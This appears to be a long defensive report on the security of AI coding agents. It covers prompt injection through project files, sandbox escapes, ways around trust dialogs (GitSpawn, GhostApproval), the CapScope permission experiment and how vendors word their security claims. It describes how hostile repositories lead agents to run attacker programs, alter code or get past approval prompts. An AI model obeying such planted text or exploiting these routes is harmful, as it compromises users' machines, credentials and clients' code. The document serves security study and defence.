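GitHub lets Copilot cloud agent download software from common package registries by default. When the agent's firewall blocks a connection, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it, so the reviewer can see a failed attack. The firewall does not cover external tool servers or the setup steps that prepare the machine.

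Copilot's other limits control what happens to the code. GitHub lets the agent push to only one branch, and somebody has to review and merge the result. The person who requested the work cannot give the required approval. GitHub also does not run the project's automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, until a person with write access approves them. A backdoor can still get into the branch, but it goes further only if a reviewer misses it. Reviewing one finished change is less tiring than answering hundreds of prompts, although Trail of Bits hid its backdoor in a list that reviewers seldom read.

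### Keeping credentials out of reach

Network limits are the last defence for a secret that the agent can already read. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including password and key files. A hostile test in the client's archive could therefore read the contractor's login keys for another client and send them out if even one network route is permitted.

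Users can list files and environment variables that sandboxed commands may not read, but Anthropic supplies no list of its own. If a command needs a credential, the sandbox can give it a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real credential when the command contacts an approved site, so the command can use the credential but can't copy it. A misled agent could still misuse the account on that site, for example by deleting something, so the credential should have few permissions.

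Anthropic uses a similar design for sessions on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a more limited credential for the repository.

This kind of isolation has to cover every tool that can read a secret. Microsoft found that the Claude Code Action isolated shell commands but not the file-reading tool, which could still reach the workflow's secrets until Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026. Microsoft recommends never giving an automated workflow all three abilities: processing untrusted text, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The contractor's agent has to read and edit the client's files, so by this rule it should have no access to secrets. Willison reached a similar view after reading Anthropic's August results, and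 wants to run agents where they have no data or tools that could do harm.

### Harm inside the permitted folder

A sandbox controls whether the agent can write to a file, but not what it writes there. If the contractor allows edits to the source folder so that the agent can fix a bug, the agent can also weaken a password check in that folder. Neither Claude Code's classifier nor the Codex reviewer reviews that edit, because it is inside the project. The contractor has to find it by comparing the old and new code or running tests that check the affected behaviour.

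The edit may do its damage later, in a program with more access than the agent had. A developer might run the project's build script from an ordinary terminal, outside the sandbox. An editor might load a changed settings file, or the client might put the repaired code on a public server. None of this requires the agent to leave the sandbox. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Pillar Security had found attacks that worked this way in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, where a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran what the agent had written.

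Protected folders close some of these routes. Claude Code's sandbox has a longer list than Codex's, and also stops commands from changing common editors' settings, shell startup files, and the scripts that Git runs automatically. The list can't include the client's source code or build scripts, because the job may involve repairing them. The contractor could reduce the remaining risk by running the finished project in an isolated environment too, at least until someone reviews the changes.

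### CapScope

The controls above mostly apply one set of permissions to a whole session. CapScope, an experimental system by Bouras and colleagues, gives each cooperating agent only the permissions for its part of the task. Those permissions come from the user's request, and nothing the agents read later can add to them.

Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call uses the request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. An ordinary program checks this prediction and sets it as the upper limit on permissions for the session. When the main agent gives part of the work to a new agent, it proposes permissions for that agent, and the program discards any that exceed the limit.

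Each permission is a pair (e, φ). Here e is the type of action (read, write or execute), and φ is a test of the action's details, such as whether a file lies inside the source folder. An action a goes ahead only if the agent holds a permission of the right type for which φ(a) is true. An agent may pass on a narrower permission (e, φ′) only if

φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every a,

meaning that the new permission allows nothing that the old one did not.

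In the example of the forged build notice, the agent that runs the tests reads an instruction to replace a signing key. This agent is not allowed to write files, so the program blocks the replacement. A second agent is allowed to edit source code and can still fix the bug. A single policy for the whole session would have to allow source edits, so it would also let the first agent replace the key.

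Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three simpler arrangements, using the five Python repairs and five hiding places described earlier. Each arrangement had 75 runs:

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy fitted to the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
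| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list blocked familiar dangerous actions, such as reading password files and running destructive commands. It made almost no difference because the planted instructions asked for ordinary actions inside the project. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so the improvement came from the permissions and not from a more resistant model. All three successful attacks were in AGENTS.md. Text in that file can influence how the main agent divides the work, and therefore which permissions it requests for the other agents.

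CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the agents with no added limits. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. In two more, the testing agent proposed the right edit, but the main agent did not pass the job to an agent that could make it. The other three repairs passed their tests but ran out of time. Much of the extra time seems to have come from agents repeating requests that CapScope had refused. The experiment did not allow human approval. A user might have ended some of those attempts or granted a missing permission.

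The results come from one model, small repairs and attacks that were not adapted to CapScope. Attacks placed in the README failed in all 15 runs, but even if the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18 percent. CapScope also needs a sandbox, because a command it allows, such as the one that runs the tests, can execute hostile code from the project. The agent that repairs the client's code already has permission to edit source files, so if it reads the hostile comment in the vendored library, CapScope would not block a harmful edit to those files.

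## What trusting a folder authorises

When the contractor starts Claude Code in the client's unpacked project, a dialog asks whether they trust the folder. Workspace trust is a user's recorded acceptance of a folder, which lets the agent act on more of the folder's contents. The harness should not start the program named in the client's settings file until the contractor accepts.

A user who accepts might mean any of four things:

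- I know who sent this project.
- I have read it.
- Its text may guide the agent.
- Its configuration may run programs on my computer.

A user who accepts the trust dialog might mean that they know who wrote the code, that they have read it, that the agent may follow its instructions, or that its configuration may run programs. A contractor working on a client's project knows the client, but neither of them may know who wrote the vendored library. The contractor has probably read little of the project, and may want an agent partly for that reason. They may be glad to have AGENTS.md explain the build. Letting configuration run programs is a much larger permission, because an attacker can then run code without first manipulating the model. The dialog records only one answer, so the harness cannot determine which of the four the user meant.

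### What acceptance enables in each product

According to Anthropic, Claude Code shows its trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted, and saves the answer for that folder. In the home directory, the answer lasts only for that session. A project can define MCP servers, programs that give the agent extra tools. Claude Code asks about those separately, except in some kinds of session.

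OpenAI's Codex separates trusting a project from reviewing its hooks. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading their own hooks. From version 0.129.0, Codex also skips a trusted project's hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition. Codex stores a hash of the definition and requires a new review if the definition changes, but it does not check the contents of a script that the hook calls. The project's MCP servers start without such a review once the user trusts the project.

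Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* compares these agents with Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. Gemini CLI's dialog lists the project's MCP servers, so users can at least see that accepting will start programs. VS Code and Cursor require users to approve a server again if its configuration changes. Cursor added this requirement in July 2025, 13 days after Check Point Research privately reported that Cursor tied approval to a server's name and didn't check the command that starts it. Check Point published the flaw in August.

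| Product | What acceptance lets the project do | If the configuration changes later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Run hooks and set environment values; MCP servers need separate approval | Loads the change without asking |
| Codex | Start MCP servers and influence settings, including those for the sandbox and approvals; hooks need separate review | Asks again about a changed hook, but not a changed MCP server |
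| Gemini CLI | Start MCP servers, which the dialog lists | Loads the change without asking |
| Cursor | Start the MCP servers that the user approves | Asks again about a changed MCP server |
| VS Code | Run project tasks; MCP servers need separate approval | Asks again about a changed MCP server |

The entries about later changes in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI rest mainly on findings that Mindgard reported to the vendors in February 2026. Users have a strong incentive to trust a folder because, if they decline, the agent falls back to a limited read-only mode or doesn't work properly, depending on the product.

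Nobody is there to answer a dialog when an agent runs from a script or automatically on a hosted runner, and Anthropic documents the trust dialog only for interactive sessions. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that a cloned repository could make Claude Code run code outside its sandbox after one keypress on a desktop and without any keypress on a runner. A copy of Anthropic's release notes in fatihky's *Compare Versions* describes a narrower fix to the commands that list MCP servers. When their output went to another program, these commands used to approve a project's servers and connect to them automatically. They now show those servers as awaiting approval.

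Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, has a command that lists the hooks an unattended run would load and marks those that still need folder trust. xAI's *Changelog* (2026) also records a fix to the interactive trust dialog, which had accepted keystrokes typed before the question appeared. Users could therefore have trusted a folder without reading the question.

### The argument from acceptance

Vendors have rejected several reports about hostile folders with much the same argument:

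1. The agent asked the user whether to trust the folder.
2. The user accepted.
3. The later effects of the folder's files are therefore intended.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the trust prompt appear before the folder's files take effect, that the user have a fair idea of what accepting would allow, and that the acceptance still apply after the files change. "Intended" is also ambiguous. The vendor may have intended the agent to start any program that a trusted project names, while the user intended only to get some tests fixed.

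### Whether the agent asked first

On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Goose, Grok Build, Alibaba's Qwen Code and Hermes. A harness often runs a Git status check to tell the model which files have changed. Git can use a helper program to speed this up in large projects, and the settings in the repository's `.git` folder can name that program. In a hostile repository, the status check ran the attacker's program with the user's privileges. The agents' developers had assumed that the check only read data.

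In several cases, the program ran before the user had agreed to anything. Blake (2026) explains in *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* that many of the checks run before the user types anything, and often before they have logged in. In Codex Desktop, the program ran "without a workspace-trust prompt, command approval, or interaction with a model", according to OpenAI's advisory, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026). It also ran outside the command sandbox. In Goose's review command, the program ran without a trust prompt and before Goose contacted a model, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026). In Hermes, the program ran only after the user sent a message.

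An ordinary clone, fetch or pull is not enough for this attack, because none of them copies the other repository's local settings. The project has to arrive as files with the `.git` folder already inside, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick. This rules out most public repositories as a route, but it does not protect the contractor, whose project came as an archive and may well include its Git history.

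The researcher Justin Steven had already described the weakness in 2022, with the same limit on delivery, according to grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*. Git's maintainers regard the setting as a feature and had no plans to change it. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how the same setting once bypassed the trust dialogs of VS Code and JetBrains editors, and later Claude Code's. The Zed editor's developers also treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 0.227.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44465* (2026).

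grith, which sells a security tool for coding agents, tested an optional Git protection that people often recommend. It did not stop this attack, because it covers repositories buried inside another project, while this one is an ordinary repository with a hostile setting. Overriding the setting each time the agent calls Git did work. An agent's developer can add that override without asking the user anything.

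The patch status below is as of early December 2026. The Codex CLI entry comes from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), and the Goose and Hermes entries come from OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) and *CVE-2026-71963* (2026).

| Agent | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first finding | Fix in 2.1.196, three days after the report | grith |
| Claude Code, second finding | Still exploitable in 2.1.252; no confirmed fix | grith |
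| Codex CLI | Fix in 0.131.0 | OpenCVE |
| Codex Desktop | Fix in 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows | OpenCVE |
| Cursor | Fix available before publication | Blake |
| Goose | Fix in 1.44.0 | OSV |
| Hermes | Fix in the source code, after 0.21.0 | OSV |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba accepted the report; no fix in 0.22.3 and none confirmed since | grith |
| Grok Build | xAI closed the report as a duplicate; no fix in 1.0.13 and none confirmed since | grith; xAI |

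Some news reports from September are misleading on this. OpenAI's advisories list fixed versions of Codex, and the Hermes record now lists a fix too, but Blake includes both among the agents that remained exploitable. xAI's notes on Grok Build versions 1.0.81 to 1.0.92, the last from 19 November, mention no fix, but xAI could have fixed the flaw in an earlier version or without a note.

The second Claude Code finding concerns ultrareview, a code review feature that can also run unattended. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket. Later, grith found that version 2.1.263 contains the override that worked in its Git test, and inferred that Anthropic had blocked this path too. But grith did not test the ultrareview path, so the inference is unconfirmed.

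OpenAI published a related advisory about Codex Desktop, which trusted a repository's setting for where Git finds its hooks. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* describes the same result, in which a program runs outside the sandbox without approval. Researchers reported the flaw in June through a hacking contest, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) confirms that OpenAI has issued an update.

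Several other flaws also undermined the premise that the agent asked first, without involving this Git setting:

- Before version 2.1.53, Claude Code read permission settings from the repository before it decided whether to show the trust dialog, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33068*.
- In versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, a file in a hostile repository could make Claude Code treat the project as part of a folder that the user had already trusted. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's location. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) records a fix in 2.1.84.
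- In January 2026, AVID (2026) listed a flaw in which Codex ran a notification program chosen by an untrusted project when the agent finished its turn.
- Cursor could run a program from inside the project while loading it, because it looked for Git there as well as in the usual places. Mindgard reported this in December 2025. When it published the details seven months later, The Hacker News (2026) found no patch and no advisory.

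Anthropic and OpenAI mostly accept that a user's decision to trust a folder cannot authorise what happened before the user was asked. They patched the flaws that allowed this and, in many cases, published vulnerability records. They argue that the user consented mainly in cases where the user did see a trust dialog.

### What the user accepted

Datadog's researchers considered Codex's separate hook review a useful control and looked for ways to run code without a hook. In Codex, an MCP server defined by the project started as soon as the user trusted the folder. In Claude Code, the project's settings could change where the harness looked for programs, so that its routine call to Git ran a program from the repository instead. Neither case required the model to respond or the user to approve a shell command.

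A careful user could have checked this project for hooks, found none, and accepted it, wrongly assuming that only hooks run programs automatically. Datadog lists other places to check, such as editor tasks, development container settings and the files that programming languages load at start-up. It warns that no list of dangerous environment settings can be complete, because any program can give a setting its own meaning. An attacker needs only one place that the user fails to check. Datadog reports no response from either vendor.

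Attackers already exploit this kind of acceptance. In a campaign Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, supposedly as part of a job interview. VS Code then ran a task from the project. When the developers accepted the trust dialog, they probably meant only that they believed the recruiter.

The user may get more chances to object when the agent asks to edit a file, but an approval prompt can be misleading too. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes this in six agents: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. The test project contained a symbolic link, which looks like a file but leads to another one elsewhere. The agents' developers had assumed that the name in the project identified the file that would change, but the edit went through the link to a sensitive file outside the project,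 such as the list of keys that can log in to the computer.

In Claude Code, the model identified in its reasoning that the harmless-looking file was a link to a settings file, but the prompt showed the user only the harmless name. Cursor and Antigravity also displayed the link's name. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file before the user could decide, so their buttons only let the user undo the edit. Augment did not ask for confirmation, and could also read files outside the project through such links.

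The vendors responded differently:

| Vendor | Response to GhostApproval |
|---|---|
| AWS (Amazon Q Developer) | Released a fix in May 2026, in language server 1.69.0 |
| Google (Antigravity) | Released a fix in May 2026 |
| Cursor | Released a fix in version 3.0 and published a vulnerability record in June 2026 |
| Augment | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced by 8 July |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced by 8 July |
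| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Rejected the report as outside its threat model; says it had already added a warning |

Anthropic reasoned that the user had trusted the directory and then confirmed the edit, so the case "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is meant to resist. In July, it added that Claude Code had warned about symbolic links since version 2.1.32, released nine days before Wiz sent its report. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected and says the warning is present from version 2.1.173. Neither company explains this discrepancy in its account. The earlier warning may have missed the case that Wiz tested.

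Wiz calls Anthropic's position coherent but objects that consent requires accurate information. This objection is hard to answer, because neither trusting the folder nor approving a prompt that names the wrong file shows which file the user is willing to change. Anthropic's argument would be much stronger if the user had approved the edit after a clear warning that it would change a file outside the project.

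### Whether acceptance covers later changes

Suppose a contractor thoroughly inspects a client's archive, finds nothing wrong and trusts the folder. A month later, the client sends a corrected version, and the contractor unpacks it over the old one. Claude Code has saved the contractor's decision to trust that folder, so it does not show the trust dialog again, even if the new settings file names a different program.

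Mindgard found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI check for trust once and then rely on that answer in later sessions, when the files may have changed. An attacker who can get a change into the project, for example through a colleague's stolen account, can use trust that the user gave months earlier. For Claude Code, Mindgard's main example was an MCP server that the user had already approved, and Mindgard also found nine other routes with the same gap.

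All three vendors closed Mindgard's reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Their reasons, as Mindgard describes them, were:

- **Anthropic** considers trust in a workspace to include the repository's future contents, and expects users to rely on code review and other normal development practices.
- **OpenAI** noted that the user had already trusted the repository. It also warned that asking again after each change could cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools did so independently.
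- **Google** classified the behaviour as intended and said it would not fix it.

Mindgard objects that the dialog doesn't mention future changes or people who join the project later. Reviewers can also miss a one-word edit to a configuration file in a large pull request, especially if they don't know that the word decides which program starts. In answer to OpenAI, this kind of configuration rarely changes, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week.

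Earlier evidence partly supports both sides. In Anthropic's controlled study, testers refused dangerous commands less often after many prompts, so OpenAI is right that extra prompts have a downside. A rare prompt about changed configuration would probably get more attention than the fiftieth request to run a command. But most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so many users might approve the change anyway.

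Mindgard suggests that the agent store hashes of the configuration files and any scripts they refer to. If something changed, the next session would pause, show the old and new text and who committed it, and ask for approval again. Codex already does part of this for hooks and, according to Mindgard, also computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration. Showing the exact change would give users more to judge by than a question about the whole folder.

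SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes how, on 3 June, an attacker added a commit to five related GitHub repositories and titled it as a routine dependency update. The commit updated no dependencies, but added a malicious program and set it to run automatically through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and the project's test command. SafeDep describes the danger to developers who clone an affected repository. If Mindgard is right, developers who had trusted an earlier copy and then pulled the update could have had less warning, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI would not have shown the trust prompt again.

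### Any build tool runs project code

The vendors' best reply is that developers already run code from the projects they work on. Installing a project's libraries, building it or running its tests can start programs its authors chose, and build tools don't usually ask first. If a developer is going to run the project's tests anyway, a hostile test could do as much damage as a hostile settings file. On this view, the agent's dialog already gives more warning than most development tools do, and asking more questions about configuration would protect against only one of many routes of attack.

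This is a good reply when the user already plans to run the project in the same place with the same permissions. Datadog similarly advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

But the comparison doesn't fit everyone who opens a folder. Someone might start an agent to find out what an unfamiliar project does before deciding whether to run it. Build tools run project code when the developer starts a build, but several of the agents above ran it while preparing to answer a question. Other development tools have added checks before project code can run. VS Code asks for trust before it runs Git in a new folder, and GitHub may require a maintainer's approval before it runs automated workflows on an outsider's pull request.

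The two kinds of code may also run under different limits. By default, Codex runs the client's tests in a sandbox without network access. The GitSpawn helper ran outside that sandbox with the user's full privileges, so in an affected version, running a hostile test could have been safer for the contractor than opening the folder. A user who accepts the risk of running project code in a sandbox has not accepted the risk of running it outside one.

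If accepting means giving permission to run the project's programs, the dialog could state this and list them, as Gemini CLI's dialog does for MCP servers. The contractor could then decide whether to open the client's project on their own computer or in an environment where an attack would do less damage.

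## What the security documentation promises

Vendors' security pages for coding agents mix very different kinds of statement, often in a single list. A sentence may describe how the program works, guarantee a result, claim only to reduce a risk, advise the user, or name a problem that the vendor won't treat as a flaw. Someone who reads them all as guarantees when choosing an agent will expect far more protection than the vendors offer.

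### Five kinds of statement

Descriptions of mechanisms are the easiest claims to check. Anthropic writes that for most web fetches Claude Code "runs a separate model call over the page". Readers can infer that this call normally happens, but not that it stops attacks, because Anthropic doesn't say how often an attacker could mislead the separate model.

A guarantee states a result without a hedge, so one counterexample shows that it doesn't hold. For Copilot cloud agent, GitHub says that comments from users without write access "are never presented to the agent". Maintainers can rely on that for comments, but it doesn't cover issue descriptions or files. Some guarantees depend on a condition that an attacker can control. OpenAI says that destructive calls to external tools in Codex "always require approval" when the tool advertises itself as destructive, but an attacker who controls the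 tool could leave out that label.

A best-effort claim means that the vendor expects a control to help but doesn't promise that it will always work. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the settings that let commands run without a prompt as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Users should expect some attacks to get past these guardrails and have another control in place. Such claims can still be precise. OpenAI writes that Codex's check on domain addresses reduces one kind of attack but doesn't eliminate it, and names the change that would prevent it completely.

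Advice to the user often points to a risk that the product's own controls leave open. OpenAI's warning to "Use this pattern only with trusted repositories" refers to running Codex with full access inside a development container. Codex then has no sandbox of its own, and a hostile project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials. OpenAI does not tell users to avoid running Codex on untrusted projects altogether, and it also describes how to keep Codex's own sandbox running inside the container. But a contractor who chose a container because they distrusted a client's archive, and then gave Codex full access inside it, would be doing what OpenAI advises against.

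Vendors exclude from scope the failures they do not count as flaws. When a developer reported that a cloned repository could make the open-source agent OpenCode run a program, the maintainers replied, "This is not covered by our threat model", according to the developer's post on DEV Community. Users shouldn't count on a patch or a public warning for an excluded problem, though it may still be harmful and may eventually be fixed. Anthropic's warning that its Claude Code Security Review action is not hardened against prompt injection has a similar effect. The Comment and Control attack took over that action through a pull request's title, and users should expect this kind of result given the warning.

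Anthropic ends its list of protections for Claude Code by saying that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". Readers therefore can't fairly read the list as more than a best-effort claim about stopping prompt injection. But the same statement is true of every security product, and it doesn't help the contractor tell which protection is likely to fail or which files to worry about.

### Strong and weak wording on the same page

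Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, written for business customers, lists terminal command restrictions among the "hard boundaries" that hold whatever the model suggests. The same document describes the list of commands that can run without approval as "best-effort, not a security boundary". These statements could both be true if the approval prompt is the boundary and the list is an exception to it. But Cursor writes both that it asks before any terminal command by default and that, from version 3.6, the default is to run listed commands, sandbox others when it can and send the rest to a classifier. The classifier is a language model, and Cursor warns that such models are unpredictable.

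Cursor is much clearer about what this means for the user's computer: "There is no security boundary between agents and your user account." Unless the user adds some isolation, the agent can access whatever the user can.

In its application card for Copilot CLI, GitHub first says that "All actions require explicit permission prompts", but later says that the program asks before running commands "that may be dangerous". Under the second description, some commands may run without a prompt, so it is the safer one to rely on. GitHub adds that users are "ultimately responsible" for the commands that Copilot CLI runs.

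In *Security*, Mistral writes that outside content "is treated as data for reasoning", then immediately warns that such content can try to redirect the agent. The statement is therefore better read as a description of what should happen than as a guarantee that the model won't obey a README. Mistral also advises users to give the agent narrow tasks, because injected instructions are then easier to spot. If the contractor asks only for one repaired test, an attempt to upload a file will look out of place to anyone watching the session.

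### What the pages cover

Some open-source projects are more open about their limits than the large vendors. In its SECURITY.md, the file where open-source projects usually explain how to report vulnerabilities, OpenCode calls its permission system "a UX feature" that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing. It advises anyone who needs real isolation to use a Docker container or a virtual machine. After an earlier flaw, a maintainer who posts as thdxr criticized the project for not having a proper SECURITY.md.

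Codewhale's *Sandbox threat model* makes the same point: "an approval is not a sandbox". The documentation also warns that choosing Codewhale's restricted workspace mode does not prove that the computer has a working sandbox. On Linux, Codewhale runs without a sandbox unless the user turns one on.

*Security*, the document for another small agent called odek, lists prompt injection as one of the two threats odek is built to resist. Its examples of where an injection can come from include a web page, a tool's response and a file outside the working directory, but not a file inside it, where the contractor's agent would find the client's README.

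The trust dialog in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, warns of unsafe actions "based on the files' content", as quoted by Mindgard. Google Cloud's more general guidance warns that coding agents usually run with all of the user's privileges and may mistake data for instructions, and it recommends running them in a constrained environment. Its examples of sources that can carry such instructions are emails, calendar events and cloud storage.

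The table compares these documents. "Not stated" means the vendor's security page does not address the point, and "not checked" again means the comparison did not cover it.

| Product | Names repository files as an injection route | Promises to filter them | Promises containment | Excludes prompt injection from vulnerability reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | No; refers to malicious text and untrusted content | No | Yes, for shell commands, if the user turns on the sandbox | Not stated as of August |
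| Codex (June 2026) | No; warns about malicious projects in one container setup | No | Yes, by default | Not stated |
| Copilot cloud agent (April and July 2026) | No; names issues and comments | No; filters issues and comments only | Yes, through a firewall and a single branch | Not stated |
| Cursor (September 2026) | No; advises against opening untrusted repositories | No; customers can write their own scanner | Partly; sandboxes commands when it can | Not stated |
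| Google Antigravity (2025) | Yes, in its trust dialog | Not checked | Not checked | From rewards, for two known issues |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web (May 2026) | Yes | No | Described on a separate page | Not stated |
| OpenCode | Not checked | Not checked | No | Excludes sandbox escapes, MCP servers and malicious configuration files |
| Codewhale | Not checked | Not checked | Depends on the operating system and settings | Not checked |
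| odek | Only files outside the working directory | Not checked | Not checked | No; names it as a threat to resist |

None of the security pages checked for a promise to filter repository files makes one. This includes Claude Code's page, even though its auto mode scans those files. More pages promise containment, because a program can enforce it without interpreting the text.

Cursor comes closest to offering a filter. Its business customers can write hooks that inspect each file before the agent reads it, and redact it or block access. But Cursor's example hooks detect passwords and personal data, and customers would have to work out for themselves how to recognise an injection.

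Cursor advises users to "use a basic text editor instead" for untrusted repositories. Its 2025 wording was milder and recommended using other tools. Cursor's desktop editor supports workspace trust but leaves it off by default, and its restricted mode breaks the AI features. A contractor who followed the advice would not open the client's archive in Cursor unless they could vouch for it.

### How Claude Code's page changed

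In September 2025, Anthropic's *How we approach security* listed "Input sanitization" among Claude Code's protections against prompt injection. The full description was "Prevents command injection by processing user inputs". Command injection is an older attack that slips an extra command into text a program passes to the shell. "User inputs" most naturally means what the user types. So Anthropic was probably not promising to remove instructions from READMEs, although the heading about prompt injection made the item easy to read that way.

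"Context-aware analysis", listed just above input sanitization, came closer to such a promise. Anthropic said that this feature detected potentially harmful instructions "by analyzing the full request", but did not say whether a request included the files the agent had read.

Both items were still on the page on 24 August 2026 but were gone by 24 November. Anthropic named no replacement for either. The most similar current item, command injection detection, had been there since 2025 and covers only the commands that the agent proposes to run. Anthropic may have dropped vague descriptions without removing anything from the program.

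Other changes to the page were more informative:

| Subject | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside the project folder | Project limits create "a clear security boundary" | The limit "is a permission prompt"; an approved command can write anywhere the user can |
| Commands that fetch web content | Blocked by default | Not approved automatically by default; a rule against one matches the command as written |
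| Web pages | A separate context window, to avoid injecting malicious prompts | For most fetches, a separate model call reads the page and passes on its answer |
| Input sanitization | Listed | Not listed |
| Context-aware analysis | Listed | Not listed |
| General warning | No system is completely immune | The same |

The phrase "clear security boundary" stayed in the documentation until at least June 2026 but was gone by August. It was probably always too strong. Claude Code had no documented shell sandbox in September 2025, so even then a command the user approved could presumably write outside the project. Anthropic had added the sandbox to the page by October 2025 but left the old wording there for months.

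Most of these edits replaced a claim about a result with a description of what the program does. Anthropic now promises less, but the limits of the protection are clearer.

Much of the November page no longer describes the default, which makes it harder to read in one respect. Five of the eight safeguards against prompt injection that Anthropic lists describe manual mode, but interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode. For example, "Unmatched commands require approval by default" applies only to manual mode. A contractor who misses that qualification at the start of the item could expect approval prompts that never appear.

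The documentation's advice to "avoid piping untrusted content directly to Claude" has not changed since 2025. Piping means sending one program's output straight into another, so the advice does not literally cover an agent that opens a client's README by itself, even though the model receives the same text either way.

### Where intended behaviour ends

Security researchers have had trouble with these pages too. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper for the security company NCC Group, reports that it was hard to tell which attacks were "by design" and which crossed a boundary that the vendor would defend. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that an action can be normal inside a trusted project but a serious flaw if it happens before the user has trusted the project. The white paper came out in July and describes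 Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as of May.

Plaskett worked out where the line runs partly from the flaws that vendors had patched:

| What happens | How vendors usually treat it |
|---|---|
| The project's code runs before the user accepts the folder | Vulnerability |
| The project's settings run a script after the user accepts | The user's responsibility |
| A command gets out of the sandbox | Vulnerability |
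| The agent does something that needs approval without asking | Vulnerability |
| The agent overwrites a protected configuration file | Vulnerability |
| The agent causes damage after the user turns off permission checks | Intended behaviour |

Vendors apply this distinction in practice. Plaskett lists nine flaws in Claude Code and one in Codex that let an agent bypass an approval prompt or a limit on file access. Many of the Claude Code flaws involved commands that were meant to be read-only but could be made to write files or run programs. Plaskett also lists five ways Cursor's agent could overwrite protected files. Cursor published advisories about these flaws, even though it calls some of its guardrails best-effort.

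Anthropic describes the project folder limit as "a permission prompt". It is a vulnerability if the prompt fails to appear, but not if the prompt appears and the user approves a harmful command.

The table omits prompt injection because Plaskett treats it as a way to deliver an attack and looks for the vulnerability in what the attack then breaks. Suppose the agent is in a mode that allows edits without asking, and the hostile line in AGENTS.md leads it to weaken a password check in the client's source code. The agent has run no command outside the sandbox and skipped no required approval prompt, so by this classification the vendor has nothing to fix, even though the edit could harm the client more than many sandbox escapes would.

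Plaskett also argues that a model's refusals "should not be considered a hard security boundary". In limited tests, models often refused steps that resembled familiar malware but carried out similar steps that looked like part of building a project. Disguising the attack with scrambled code made refusals more likely. Developers of the harness therefore have to assume that the model may attempt something dangerous.

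The classification is least clear when the security boundary is an approval dialog. Claude Code can write and run scripts called dynamic workflows, and as of May it ran them without an operating system sandbox. Plaskett expects the approval dialog to be the boundary for these scripts, but users can approve a script without opening it. Plaskett would class a misleading dialog as a flaw, and quotes a category, apparently from Anthropic's reporting rules, for prompts that display "different information than what will actually be executed". In GhostApproval, the prompt showed a harmless name for a sensitive file. That seems to fit the category, but Anthropic placed GhostApproval outside its threat model.

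The vendor's responsibility is also hard to separate from the user's in Cursor's desktop editor, because by default it has no trust dialog for the user to accept. Plaskett describes projects in the editor as implicitly trusted.

The white paper mainly records how vendors draw the line, so it can't show whether the line is in the right place. It also leaves out external tool servers and hosted agents, and focuses on attacks that run code rather than those that steal data. Some of the sharpest disputes concern these topics.

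### Which reports vendors accept

Vendors' rules for vulnerability reports are a better guide to their commitments than most lists of protections. Under these rules, a problem can be ineligible for a reward, not count as a vulnerability, or both. Google (2023) set criteria under which security and abuse issues in its AI products could qualify, but issues it already knew about earned no reward.

Antigravity shows the effect of that exception. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google's reporting page listed as "known issues" two attacks through the product's browser agent, in which a prompt injection either stole data or ran code. Google accepted that these were problems and was working on them, but outside researchers could not earn a reward for finding them again.

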